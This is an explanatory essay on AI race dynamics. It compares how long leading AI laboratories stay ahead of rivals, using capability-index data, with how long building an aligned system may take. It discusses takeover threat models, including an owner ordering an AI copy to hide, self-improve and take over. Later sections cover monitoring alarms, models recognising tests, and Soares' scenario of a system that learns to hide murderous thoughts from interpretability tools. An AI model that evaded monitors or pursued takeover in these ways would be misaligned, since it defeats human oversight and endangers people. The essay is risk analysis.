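# Lead times between AI projects and the risk that an unaligned system is built first

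## The argument and its premises

An AI project's lead time is the time its nearest competitor needs to reach the project's current capability. It matters to people who study catastrophic risks from AI because a project able to build a very powerful system may still need months or years before it can build a safe one. If a careless competitor catches up in the meantime, the first very powerful system anyone runs may be unsafe.

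Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave a short version of this argument in a text chat with invited guests in early September 2021. MIRI, a non-profit that works on the safety of advanced AI, published an edited transcript that November (MIRI, 2021). One guest asked whether his pessimism came from technical difficulties or from the difficulty of getting people to cooperate. Yudkowsky answered that it came from technical difficulties, and said that even a handful of cooperating projects could do nothing to stop somebody else from building a lethal system "3 months or 2 years later".

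Another message then summarised his position and asked him to correct it. According to the summary, the nearest competitor in building an AGI is at most N years behind, where N is less than two. Building an aligned AGI takes more than N years longer, even for a project that can already build an unaligned one. So at some point a competitor who does not care about safety builds the unaligned AGI. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. A system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers intend even when it is very capable, and unaligned otherwise.

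The guest asked how this could happen if nobody wants an unaligned AGI. Yudkowsky did not dispute the guest's summary. He thought many of the organisations then in the field would eagerly build such a system because it would be exciting or profitable and they did not expect it to destroy the world. In the sequence he sketched, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, builds AGI first. Another laboratory follows about a year later, unless China, France or someone else steals the code at once and runs it with more computation. If the second laboratory is Anthropic, he could "maybe" see it holding back as well. After two years the technology starts to reach Facebook AI Research (part of the company now called Meta), hobbyists at home, and intelligence agencies that steal copies from each other. He did not see how the world survives past that point.

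The argument requires relatively careful projects to be ahead of less careful ones, but these need not be the projects named in 2021. In a preface to the transcript, Yudkowsky said that some leading people at DeepMind and Anthropic would probably rather coordinate than destroy the world. He was pessimistic about what would happen once the technology had spread beyond them.

Bergal (2020), in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, described a class of scenarios in which a very large number of people can build unsafe AGI before anyone can build safe AGI. She thought this was most likely if safe AGI is considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI, if progress is limited by software rather than computing power, if individuals' computing power grows quickly, and if organisations are bad at keeping software secret. As evidence, she cited the machine learning of the time, in which large organisations made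 most of the advances and smaller teams soon reproduced them with far fewer resources. She was unsure whether the scenarios deserved their own category. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, later wrote that two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five other actors can too. He did not explain how he arrived at five.

### What a competitor needs in order to catch up

A competitor may need years or only an afternoon to catch up, depending on which parts of the leading project's AI model it can get.

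A present-day model is a network of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, a number called a weight. In training, a program feeds the model a vast quantity of examples and adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes, so nobody chooses them by hand. The first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers then refine the model in further rounds, for instance by rewarding desirable outputs. Running the finished model is called inference. The model takes an input and computes an output using the weights it already has.

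People often speak of "stealing the code" of an AI system, as Yudkowsky did in 2021, but this can mean stealing either the training program or the trained weights. Karnofsky (2022), in *Racing through a minefield*, noted that the training program may be fairly simple and not worth much on its own, whereas the weights are nearly all one needs for a working copy. A thief with only the program would still have to find the chips and data and carry out the training, while a thief with the weights would need only enough computers to run them.

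Methods, code and models also spread without theft. Researchers publish papers and change employers. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, so that it gains some of the stronger model's ability. Distillation alone cannot move anyone past the leader, because it requires a stronger model to learn from. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as a way for advanced capabilities to spread even when a developer keeps its weights private. Below, "diffusion" means the spread of methods, code and trained models from the leader to others by any of these routes.

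### The five premises

The leader is the project with the most capable system, and a follower is any project behind it. L is the lead time, as defined at the start. T is the alignment time, the extra time a project needs to build an aligned AGI once it could build an unaligned one. The argument has five premises.

1. L is short. In the 2021 version it is under two years.
2. T is longer than L.
3. Diffusion keeps adding projects that can build AGI.
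4. At least one of these projects is safety-indifferent, meaning that it would build or run a powerful system without adequate alignment work, whatever its motive.
5. One unaligned AGI is enough for a catastrophe, and nothing stops it in time.

A short lead is dangerous only if alignment takes longer than the lead, and even a ten-year lead would be too short if alignment took eleven years. The first premise, that L is short, only makes it more plausible that T exceeds L. If L were long enough, the leader could finish its alignment work before anyone else caught up, and the remaining danger would be that the leader was too impatient to do so.

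T begins when an unaligned AGI first becomes possible, so alignment research done before that date shortens T. T also depends on how strictly "aligned" is defined. Yudkowsky sets a low standard in *AGI Ruin*, where he would accept a powerful AGI that completes one decisive engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Pointing out that perfect alignment is unnecessary therefore cannot reduce his T much.

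If T is shorter than L, an aligned AGI exists before any follower can build an unaligned one, and the conclusion fails as stated, but the world may still not be safe. Bergal mentioned a related case in which someone builds safe AGI first but cannot use it to protect the world against unsafe AGI that others create soon afterwards. Seth Herd made a similar argument in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024). Herd expects developers to succeed in making AGI that follows its owner's orders, and expects AGI to keep spreading until some owner orders a copy to hide, improve itself and take over. That last system is aligned by the definition used here because it does what its owner intends, so the danger comes from the owner.

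Even if T is small, the risk remains, because a competitor might skip the safety work however easy it is. Karnofsky considered the case where safe systems take only about 10% more effort than dangerous ones, and still found it nerve-wracking because so many different players might skip the extra 10%.

If diffusion stopped, the number of projects that have to behave well would stay small and fixed, and an agreement among them could last until alignment was solved. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that if all the powerful actors hold back, they only postpone the deadline, unless progress in both computer hardware and software stops completely. That follows if weaker and weaker actors keep gaining the ability to build AGI, but not if AGI always needs a giant data centre, which is why Bergal gave so much weight to whether software or computing power is the bottleneck.

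The fourth premise can hold even if nobody intends harm, because a company satisfies it by building an unaligned system that it sincerely believes to be harmless. If the premise is false, every project able to build an unaligned AGI declines to, so there is no deadline and T can be as long as it needs to be. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who joined the 2021 discussion under his own name, leaned towards thinking it false. He wrote that nobody powerful wants unsafe AI, though they do want what AI can do for them. Karnofsky was more pessimistic about people's motives in a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He rejected the idea that everyone in the race would like to slow down but feels unable to, because he thought many of them do want to race. A project that wants to race may still care about safety and could decline to run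 a system it believes to be dangerous.

Diffusion also makes the fourth premise more probable. Suppose, for illustration, that each capable project has a probability p of being safety-indifferent, independently of the others. Among n projects, the probability that at least one is safety-indifferent is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 10%, this probability is 19% for two projects, 65% for ten and 88% for twenty. Real projects are not independent, since a law or a frightening accident could make all of them more careful at once, and a general mood of haste could make them all less careful. But unless p falls as n grows, a world with many capable projects is very likely to contain a safety-indifferent one.

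In the fifth premise, a catastrophe means at least a loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Yudkowsky expects everyone to die. He stresses that developers can learn from the failures of weaker systems but not from a failure that kills them. If a single unaligned AGI caused only an accident that people could contain and study, developers could achieve alignment by trial and error, and being second would not be fatal. Some commenters on Herd's essay doubted that attack has such an advantage over defence. One thought biotechnology came closest to this but saw no reason to assume that other fields resemble it.

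The other claim, that nothing stops the unaligned system in time, is false if defenders are strong enough. Karnofsky hopes that cautious actors will always have enough combined power to contain the incautious ones, either by preventing them from deploying misaligned systems or by preventing those systems from causing a catastrophe. Yudkowsky thinks that only a "pivotal act" would suffice: an action by the holder of an aligned system that prevents anyone from building an unaligned one.

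### An illustration in months

The dates below are invented to follow the rough spacing of Yudkowsky's sequence and are not a forecast. At month 0 the leader becomes able to build an unaligned AGI and starts work on an aligned one. A second laboratory becomes able to build an unaligned AGI at month 12, so the lead, L, is 12 months. By month 24 many others can build one too, and at least one of them is indifferent to safety. The leader never runs an unaligned AGI, and anyone who does not hold back runs one as soon as possible.

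| Alignment time (T) | Second laboratory does not hold back | Second laboratory holds back | Safety-indifferent thief has the weights at month 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | Aligned first, by 3 months | Aligned first, by 15 months | Unaligned first, by 9 months |
| 18 months | Unaligned first, by 6 months | Aligned first, by 6 months | Unaligned first, by 18 months |
| 30 months | Unaligned first, by 18 months | Unaligned first, by 6 months | Unaligned first, by 30 months |

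Restraint by the second laboratory moves the deadline from month 12 to month 24. This changes which system is built first only if T falls between those dates, as it does at 18 months. If T is 9 months, the leader finishes first anyway, although restraint gives it 15 months instead of 3 to do something useful with an aligned AGI. If T is 30 months, restraint delays the unaligned system by a year, but that system still comes first. Neither laboratory knows T. At month 12, with alignment unfinished, an 18-month problem and a 30-month problem may be hard to tell apart, so the second laboratory has to decide whether to hold back without knowing whether doing so will help.

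L can also vary. Yudkowsky warned in the 2021 chat that a leader who starts keeping its work secret only in the last months, when everyone can see that AGI is coming, will already have published nearly all the prerequisites. He guessed that somebody else would then need about three more months. If the second laboratory catches up at month 3 instead of month 12 and presses ahead, even a T of 9 months is six months too long.

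If someone steals the weights and has the computers to run them, L falls to zero. If the thief is also indifferent to safety, no positive value of T is short enough. A thief who steals only the training program takes somewhat longer. If training takes three months, the unaligned system arrives at month 3, which is still earlier than in any row of the table.

A thief may also choose not to run the code, in which case the first two columns apply again until someone else steals a copy. Yudkowsky imagined a case in which the Chinese, Russian and French intelligence services all obtain the code. China and Russia sensibly decide not to run it, but France gives it to three French companies.

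## Lead time and its present length

If C(t) is the leader's capability at time t and F(t) is the follower's, the lead time L(t) is the smallest d for which F(t + d) ≥ C(t). On a graph of capability against time, L(t) is the horizontal distance from the leader's curve to the follower's, and the capability gap, C(t) − F(t), is the vertical distance.

Nobody can observe L in the present, because it depends on what the follower does next. An observer can work out only the follower's lag, which is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. The lag equals the lead if the follower retraces the leader's path at the same speed. It overstates the lead if the follower is speeding up and understates it if the follower is slowing down. Nearly all published figures are lags, so anyone who uses them for L assumes that followers will continue at their past pace.

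### A common scale for capability

Researchers need a single scale to compare models released years apart. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, and it stops separating the best models once they solve nearly all of it. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, therefore combines the results of many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from its ECI. The units are arbitrary. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, has an ECI of 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, has an ECI of 150.

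OpenAI's GPT-4 gives a simple example of L on this scale. Epoch AI found that no public model surpassed it between its release on 14 March 2023 and 29 February 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. Judged by public models alone, OpenAI's lead was 352 days when it released GPT-4. By 1 February 2024 the lead had fallen to 28 days, because OpenAI had released nothing better and Anthropic was about to catch up. L jumps when the leader improves, then shrinks by one day each day until the leader improves again.

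### Months and points

If a follower matches each of the leader's scores four months later, its lag stays at four months. But the gap in points is whatever the leader gained in the last four months, so it widens when progress accelerates.

Epoch AI estimates that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024. It also found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem in writing before they answer) came out, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch earlier estimated the recent rate at about 15 points a year. The table multiplies these rates by the length of the lag. The last row is hypothetical.

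| Leader's progress | Gap at a 4-month lag | Gap at a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points a year | 2.0 points | 3.5 points |
| 14 points a year | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 15 points a year | 5.0 points | 8.8 points |
| 30 points a year | 10.0 points | 17.5 points |

GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, scores 8.6 points higher than GPT-5. At the present rate of progress, a project seven months behind trails the leader by about the same amount.

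A fixed gap in points is a shorter gap in time when the leader improves faster. A follower that stays 5 points behind is ten months behind when the leader gains 6 points a year, a little over four months behind at 14 points a year, and two months behind at 30.

The lead L must be measured in calendar time to be compared with the alignment time T. If progress doubled in speed and every follower stayed the same number of months behind, the leader would have no extra time for alignment work. Its system would be more capable relative to its rivals' systems, however, which could matter if it had to defend itself or others against a rival's unaligned system.

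Converting ECI points into months works only on average, because the best score rises in jumps. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave it an ECI of 166, level with Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 29 days earlier. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 3 points higher, which is two and a half months of progress at 14 points a year. Google was therefore one month behind if the lag is counted from the release of the model it matched, or two and a half months behind if it is converted from points. The two measures also differ for open-weight models. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 they have been four months and 8 points behind on average, although four months at the usual rate would be less than 5 points.

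### The leading closed laboratories

Seventeen models in turn led the Epoch Capabilities Index between GPT-4's fall from first place and June 2026. Epoch AI calculates that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led longest, for 98 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* also reports that the lead changed 17 times.

However, a new top model does not always come from a different company. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until OpenAI's o1 replaced it. Between 16 April and 18 November 2025, the lead passed from o3 to o3-pro, then to GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, all OpenAI models. The company led for 216 days, although none of these models led for much longer than two months.

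OpenAI did not have a lead time of 216 days either, since it stayed in front by releasing better models. L at the moment of a release is the time until the first rival model reaches the same score. The table uses the scores that Epoch published in mid-2026.

| Leading model | Release | ECI | Rival that matched it | Release | ECI | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.1 | Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 Jul 2025 | 147.1 | 84 |
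| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.4 | 103 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.4 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 11 Dec 2025 | 153.8 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 11 Dec 2025 | 154.7 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 5 Feb 2026 | 155.6 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 Mar 2026 | 157.9 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 28 May 2026 | 158.3 | 84 |

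Later releases fit the same range. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Anthropic followed with Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and in October Mantell and Stewart ranked the two models joint first. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 against Astra's 169, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. So OpenAI's lead from Astra's release lasted 19 days if a tie counts as catching up, and 67 days if it does not.

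This may not have been a tie. Bogaart and colleagues describe a new statistical method for estimating the probability that one model is more capable than another. By this method, Astra has a 72% chance of being more capable than Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1, although Astra and Fable 5.1 are only about 3 points apart.

The exact day counts are uncertain. Epoch counts any increase in the top estimated score, however small, as a change of leader, and it says that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases. The uncertainty interval for GPT-5.4 Pro's score runs from 155.4 to 165.5, which is equivalent to more than eight months of progress. Epoch also recalculates old scores as it adds models and benchmarks, so the record shows its current estimate of who was ahead at the time. These uncertainties would not turn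 a lead of weeks into one of two years, the upper limit in the 2021 version of the argument.

If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would all hold back, the lead that matters is their lead over the next project. One candidate is Meta, whose April 2026 model, Muse Spark, scored 154.6, about the same as GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 118 days earlier. xAI was further behind that month, with a score of 148.9 for a beta version of Grok 4.3, and the best Chinese models had already overtaken xAI.

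### The United States and China

Every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since 2023 has come from an American developer. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have lagged by seven months on average, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14. For each day, Epoch calculates how long ago the leading American model last scored no higher than the best Chinese model did on that day. It counts scores within one point of each other as equal. The 14-month lag was behind GPT-4, which no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024.

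Epoch's comparison seems to use data up to December 2025, when no Chinese model had yet surpassed o3. The mid-2026 scores allow a rough update. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 passed o3 in late January 2026, a little over nine months after o3's release. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, passed GPT-5 after eight months, with a score of 150.7 in April 2026. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max came within a quarter of a point of Gemini 3 Pro in May, after six months. These counts start on the day of the American release, when the lead is longest. Epoch's seven-month average is compatible with these counts because it covers all days, including those when a Chinese developer has just caught up with an older American model.

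The US government also evaluates models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. In November 2025 CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in areas including hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics. It found that the model was the most capable from China at the time of its release, but behind the leading American models. In April 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier, based on a comparison of the two countries' most capable publicly released models on a suite of benchmarks.

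CAISI's estimate agrees with Epoch's scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 149.7, within a point of GPT-5, and came out eight and a half months after it. But another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, had come out four days earlier and scored higher, at 151.4. It passed GPT-5 Pro about six and a half months after that model's release. Evaluating one model can therefore exaggerate a whole country's lag. CAISI also has an institutional interest in the answer, because it is part of the Commerce Department, which sets the rules on which chips Chinese companies may use. Epoch is independent, so its agreement makes this less worrying.

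Other estimates from the second half of 2026 are close to these. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, published in late November, predicts that the lag may grow to as much as nine months with the next Chinese models, because of tighter American rules on renting chips and new defences against distillation.

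Newspapers often report a much smaller gap because they compare scores instead of time. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 found a 2.7% difference between the top American and Chinese models, according to Caixin Global (2026), which described the gap as largely closed. In October, *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis that put the gap at a record low of 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year and 9% in May. The figure comes from LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles on which DeepSeek's best score was 81.1 and Anthropic's was 83.4.

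A 3% gap does not correspond to a fixed number of months, because the conversion depends on how fast the best score was rising. On a test with a maximum score, the best score rises more slowly as models approach the maximum, so a developer could be half a year behind and only two points lower. The gap also depends on the test. Tom's Hardware compared the two countries on another index, from the company Artificial Analysis, and found Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47. This was a gap of 28%, less than two months after the record low. Anthropic had released a stronger model in the meantime, and Artificial Analysis had added tests on which Chinese models do worse.

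All these comparisons could understate the lag of a follower that trains for the tests. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a commentary on a Chinese model from Z.ai, says a mild form of this is standard practice at a remarkable number of laboratories, many of which buy training data for the benchmarks where they are behind. The commentary accepts that GLM-5.3's scores are genuine but says the model is probably narrower than its American competitors. If a follower tunes its models to the tests more than the leader does, its real lag is longer than the measured lag. If everyone does so equally, the measured lag may be about right even though all the scores are inflated.

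### Models that laboratories keep to themselves

The figures so far date a capability from its public release, but L depends on when each project actually had it. Suppose the leader keeps a finished model private for some months before release, and the follower does the same with its own. Then

L = gap between release dates + leader's delay − follower's delay.

Delays before release don't distort the measured lead if they are equal, but if the leader waits longer, its true lead is longer than the public one. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* therefore adds two months, a personal estimate, to Epoch's seven-month estimate of the US lead over China. Anthropic and OpenAI often hold their most capable models for months, while there is evidence that Chinese laboratories rush theirs out.

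A model's release can come months after its announcement. According to Epoch's data, OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. OpenAI may have improved o3 in between, so the December version was not necessarily as good as the released one. Some models are left out of the comparison entirely. In mid-2026, Epoch's data included an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview but no score for it, although 80,000 Hours calls Claude Mythos the first AI model to raise serious national security concerns.

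Among the leading American laboratories, the correction for how long each company holds a model before release is as large as the public lead itself. Suppose the leader releases a model two months before its rival, after holding it for one month, and the rival holds its own model for four months before release. The formula gives 2 + 1 − 4 = −1, so the rival had the capability a month earlier. With public leads of three weeks to three and a half months, outsiders cannot be sure which of these companies is ahead at a given moment. The companies may not know either, since each sees only its own unreleased models.

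### Computing power

The gap in computing power between the United States and China is much larger than the gap in capability. According to ChinaTalk, the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. For the countries as a whole, Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one.

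The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimated from the historical relation between computing power and capability that the 16-fold American advantage in computing power should produce a lead of about 13 months. The lead does not grow in proportion to the advantage, because each further step in capability takes a multiple of the computing power that the last one took. If the relation is steady, each doubling of the advantage adds a little over three months, since 16 is four doublings. Halving the advantage would then shorten the lead to about ten months.

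The observed lag is only about half of IFP's 13 months. IFP attributes the difference to distillation, and ChinaTalk adds other benefits of being second, such as copying efficiency improvements that American laboratories have already tried out. A follower would need longer still to acquire the leader's computing power. Bogaart and colleagues report that new AI computing capacity grows about 2.5-fold a year. A laboratory whose computing power grew at that rate would need three years to increase it 16-fold. L would be three years if the laboratory had to wait that long to match today's leading models, but it plainly does not.

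Computing power still matters when two projects have equally good models. The project with 16 times as much can run about 16 times as many copies, or run its copies for longer on each problem. So a follower may match the leader on the ECI, which scores models, and still be well behind in what it can do with its models.

### Past races and decisive leads

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September 2026 that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make the United States comfortable with slowing down, and none of them had a clear answer. In the argument about alignment, a lead is long enough if it exceeds T, whatever the rival's nationality.

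In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked when a lead would let one project dominate the rest. He collected the dates when countries acquired several strategically important technologies in the twentieth century. Four of the races for these technologies show roughly how long such leads have been.

| Technology | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | United Kingdom, 1952 |
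| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | United Kingdom, 1957 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | France, 1965 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | China, 2003 |

In past technology races between countries, the second country took between a few weeks and four years to match the first. Present leads in AI are at the short end of this range. Even in the historical cases, the length of a lead depends on what counts as the same capability. The Soviet hydrogen bomb of 1953 got only part of its energy from fusion, and the Soviet Union did not test a two-stage design like the American one of 1952 until 1955. Measured to the 1955 test, the American lead was three years instead of one.

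AI differs more from these past races in how soon others follow the first two. The third country arrived between five and 42 years after the first, whereas in AI the third company arrives within months and several Chinese developers within a year. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and a rocket programme needs factories and launch sites, which few countries were able or willing to pay for. AI developers also need expensive hardware, but many of them can buy or rent it, and much of what else they need is knowledge. An agreement between the first two projects would therefore have gained much more time in the past races than it would in AI today.

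Bostrom calls a lead decisive if it gives a project enough of an advantage to dominate the world. Whether a lead is decisive depends on how long it is compared with the takeoff, the passage from AI at about the human level to AI far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, the first project almost certainly finishes before the second one starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. If it lasts months or years, he thinks either outcome could easily happen. He also expects leads to have some minimum length, because a rival that has chosen a worse approach may need many months to switch to a better one, even if it can watch the leader closely.

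On current figures, a two-month lead would be decisive only if the takeoff were very fast. At 14 points a year, two months of progress is a little over 2 points, which would hardly give the leader a decisive advantage. If, for illustration, AI systems took over AI research and progress became 20 times faster, a follower still two months behind would trail by about 47 points. That is slightly more than the gap of about 43 points between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, which were released three and a half years apart.

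Acceleration would make the leader's advantage decisive only if the leader kept going at full speed. A leader that could build an unaligned AGI but stops to work on alignment gives up that acceleration, while the follower continues to approach at the old rate. A large advantage also protects no one unless its holder uses it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, and the Soviet Union built its own anyway.

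## Alignment time

Nobody has measured T, because nobody has built an AGI of either kind. Published estimates rely on comparisons with other kinds of engineering and on guesses about how much research remains. In 2026 researchers began to test how quickly AI systems can do some of that research.

### The 2017 estimate

Yudkowsky (2017) proposed a lower bound for T in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*. He wrote it as a proposition for readers to vote on at Arbital, a website for explanations and debates.

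Yudkowsky compared two projects with the same ideas and discoveries about AI capabilities and similar computing power. The responsible project builds an aligned advanced AI, hurrying where it can but taking enough care to keep its chance of success above 25%. The careless project cuts every possible corner and builds an unaligned superintelligence with no limits on what it does. He claimed that the responsible project ordinarily needs at least 50% more serial time (calendar time, regardless of how many people are working) than the careless one, or two years more, whichever is less.

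If D is the time the careless project takes, the claim is that T is at least D/2 or two years, whichever is smaller. The bound is three months if D is six months and one year if D is two years. It exceeds 103 days, the longest recent lead among American laboratories in the table above, if D is more than about seven months, and it exceeds the average American lead over China, seven months, if D is more than 14 months.

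The bound is hard to apply because D depends on where the two projects start. If the leader already has most of what it needs for an AGI, D may be under a year, and the bound is then only a few months. The responsible project may also build something more modest than the careless project's unlimited superintelligence. A success rate of 25% is also low, and a project that wanted to be 90% sure of success would need longer than the bound suggests.

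Yudkowsky's main reason is that other kinds of engineering take at least 50% longer when safety matters. He thinks this is normal for any system that must avoid even one catastrophic failure, work the first time in conditions nobody can test in advance, or withstand strong pressures that push it into unusual behaviour. An advanced AI has to do all three. He gives the example of a space probe, which engineers check with extraordinary care because they cannot repair it after launch. He also says that NASA has written nearly bug-free code at 100 times the usual cost per line, and that surgeons would work much faster on large plants if they were allowed to kill 10% of the plants.

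He also listed specific delays he expects in an AI project. The responsible team has to build extra parts for monitoring, perhaps including a separate AI, trained on different data, that inspects the main one. People have to approve the system's major actions, so it can take them no faster than people can review them. Before the system acts, they question it at length about the results it predicts. The team may refuse to rent cloud computers because it doesn't trust the provider with the code. When something surprising happens, the team stops to find out why, whereas a careless team would try patches until the system seemed to work.

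MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue by Yudkowsky about secure software, repeats the same bound and calls it very optimistic. It also argues more generally that if two teams have the same tools, any fast way of working carefully can be turned into a faster, careless one by leaving out the checks. One character asks whether good security practice might make a project so much tidier that it finishes first. The security expert replies that the developers of OpenBSD, a secure operating system, do not work faster per line of code than those of Ubuntu, a popular one.

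This is a good argument that T is not negative, but it gives little evidence of how large T is. NASA's factor of 100 is in money, and a richer project could pay it without taking 100 times as long. OpenBSD's sacrifice was partly in features, since according to the same dialogue it cannot do a tenth of what Ubuntu does. None of the examples gives finishing dates for two teams that started with the same tools. Yudkowsky also chose cases in which safety takes a lot of extra resources. In other cases it takes few, as with error-correcting codes for digital signals.

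The space probe is the closest of these analogies if a failed AGI would kill the people who could have repaired it. But AI developers train a model rather than designing it part by part as engineers design a probe, and they mostly do not understand its workings. They cannot review it line by line as NASA reviews its code, which may make T longer. However, they can make a thousand copies of a model, put each in a different simulated emergency and go back to an earlier version if they dislike the results. This is a great advantage over space engineers if the model behaves in tests as it would elsewhere, but a much smaller one if the model can recognise a test.

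### Work that extra staff cannot speed up

A government alarmed about AGI could hire thousands of alignment researchers, but this might not shorten T. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, explains why with a hypothetical example. Suppose aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that different people can work on at the same time. The other 100 consist of four 25-year pieces that nobody can finish sooner, because each step within a piece depends on the one before.

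If everyone works productively, the project takes this long:

| Researchers | Years to finish |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100 |
| 20 | 50 |
| 40 | 25 |
| 400 | 25 |

With 40 researchers, four spend 25 years on the long pieces while the other 36 complete the 900 person-years of divisible work. Adding a 41st researcher saves no time, because the long pieces still take 25 years. Soares thinks a real project would waste most of its staff. He suggests that the divisible work would take 1,800 people ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time.

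Suppose that AGI is 26 years away. If the long pieces start today, they are ready a year early and T is zero. If someone speeds up AGI by two years, the long pieces are ready a year late and T is one year, even if the same person also completes all 900 years of divisible research. Soares uses the example to argue against researchers who justify advancing AI capabilities by saying that they advance alignment even more.

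He expects the parts of the work that take longest to be theoretical. Many people can share the work of observing how models behave, but finding the right concepts may take one person years of thought. He gives Einstein's general relativity as an example. Sometimes a field has to wait for a new generation of researchers who grew up with the old concepts and can see what is wrong with them. He doubts that a field could go through this three times in five years, however many people joined it.

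The numbers in the example are made up, and Soares says his real picture is more complicated. The disagreement is about whether alignment needs such a long chain of theory. If it does, a leader with a two-month lead cannot complete the chain by hiring more researchers. Researchers who think faster might help more. An AI system that reasoned 20 times as fast as a person could get through 25 years of pure thought in 15 months, although it would still have to wait for any experiments.

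### Discoveries that force a redesign

T also depends on what developers find when they look closely at their first AGI. In July 2017 Soares wrote a list of such discoveries, later published as *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*. He imagined a company called DeepAI that had built a capable general system, mostly with familiar machine learning methods. If the company were reckless, it could have the system repeatedly improving itself within a year. He asked what might make the company stop and rebuild large parts of the system.

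In one case, the developers want an alarm that goes off when the system thinks about something forbidden. They find that its thoughts are spread over many parts that were never designed to be monitored, or that its internal language changes faster than their tools can track. They have to redesign the system before they can add the alarm.

In another case, the programmers forbid the system to think about ways to deceive people, and it loses the ability to ask them clarifying questions. Or they stop it from thinking about geopolitics and it stops thinking altogether, because one part of the system had been managing an internal resource by having another part answer hypothetical questions about geopolitics.

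The developers may also be unable to give the system the goal they want. They trained it by rewarding it on huge numbers of examples, but there are no examples of the task they now need done, such as designing a machine that builds things atom by atom. They would have to find the right concept inside the system and connect it to whatever drives its behaviour, and the system provides no way to do this.

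A fourth case is a system that outsiders can easily trick or blackmail. If the company's plan requires the system to operate among hostile people, Soares expects that hardening it will take many months of work.

He gives no total for T. According to a note above the list, he and Yudkowsky expect many such difficulties, and a careful group needs more than a year of lead time. That is several times the recent leads among American laboratories. The list supports such a figure only if a project meets one bad problem, or several that it cannot work on all at once.

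Soares later warned that the list was narrow, because he had written down the first things he thought of one day, and he worried that readers would take these examples for most of the problem. He now expects the real difficulty to come earlier and be more embarrassing. In his scenario, the developers have a mass of numbers and a few tools that give them glimpses of the system's simpler thoughts. These glimpses show that the system is trying to kill everyone, and the developers have no idea how to change that. If they train it until the tools stop showing such thoughts, it may only learn to have them where the tools cannot detect them.

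If this is right, T is not the total time needed to fix individual faults, so a team could not estimate it by counting the faults it knows about. The team might have no method that works at all.

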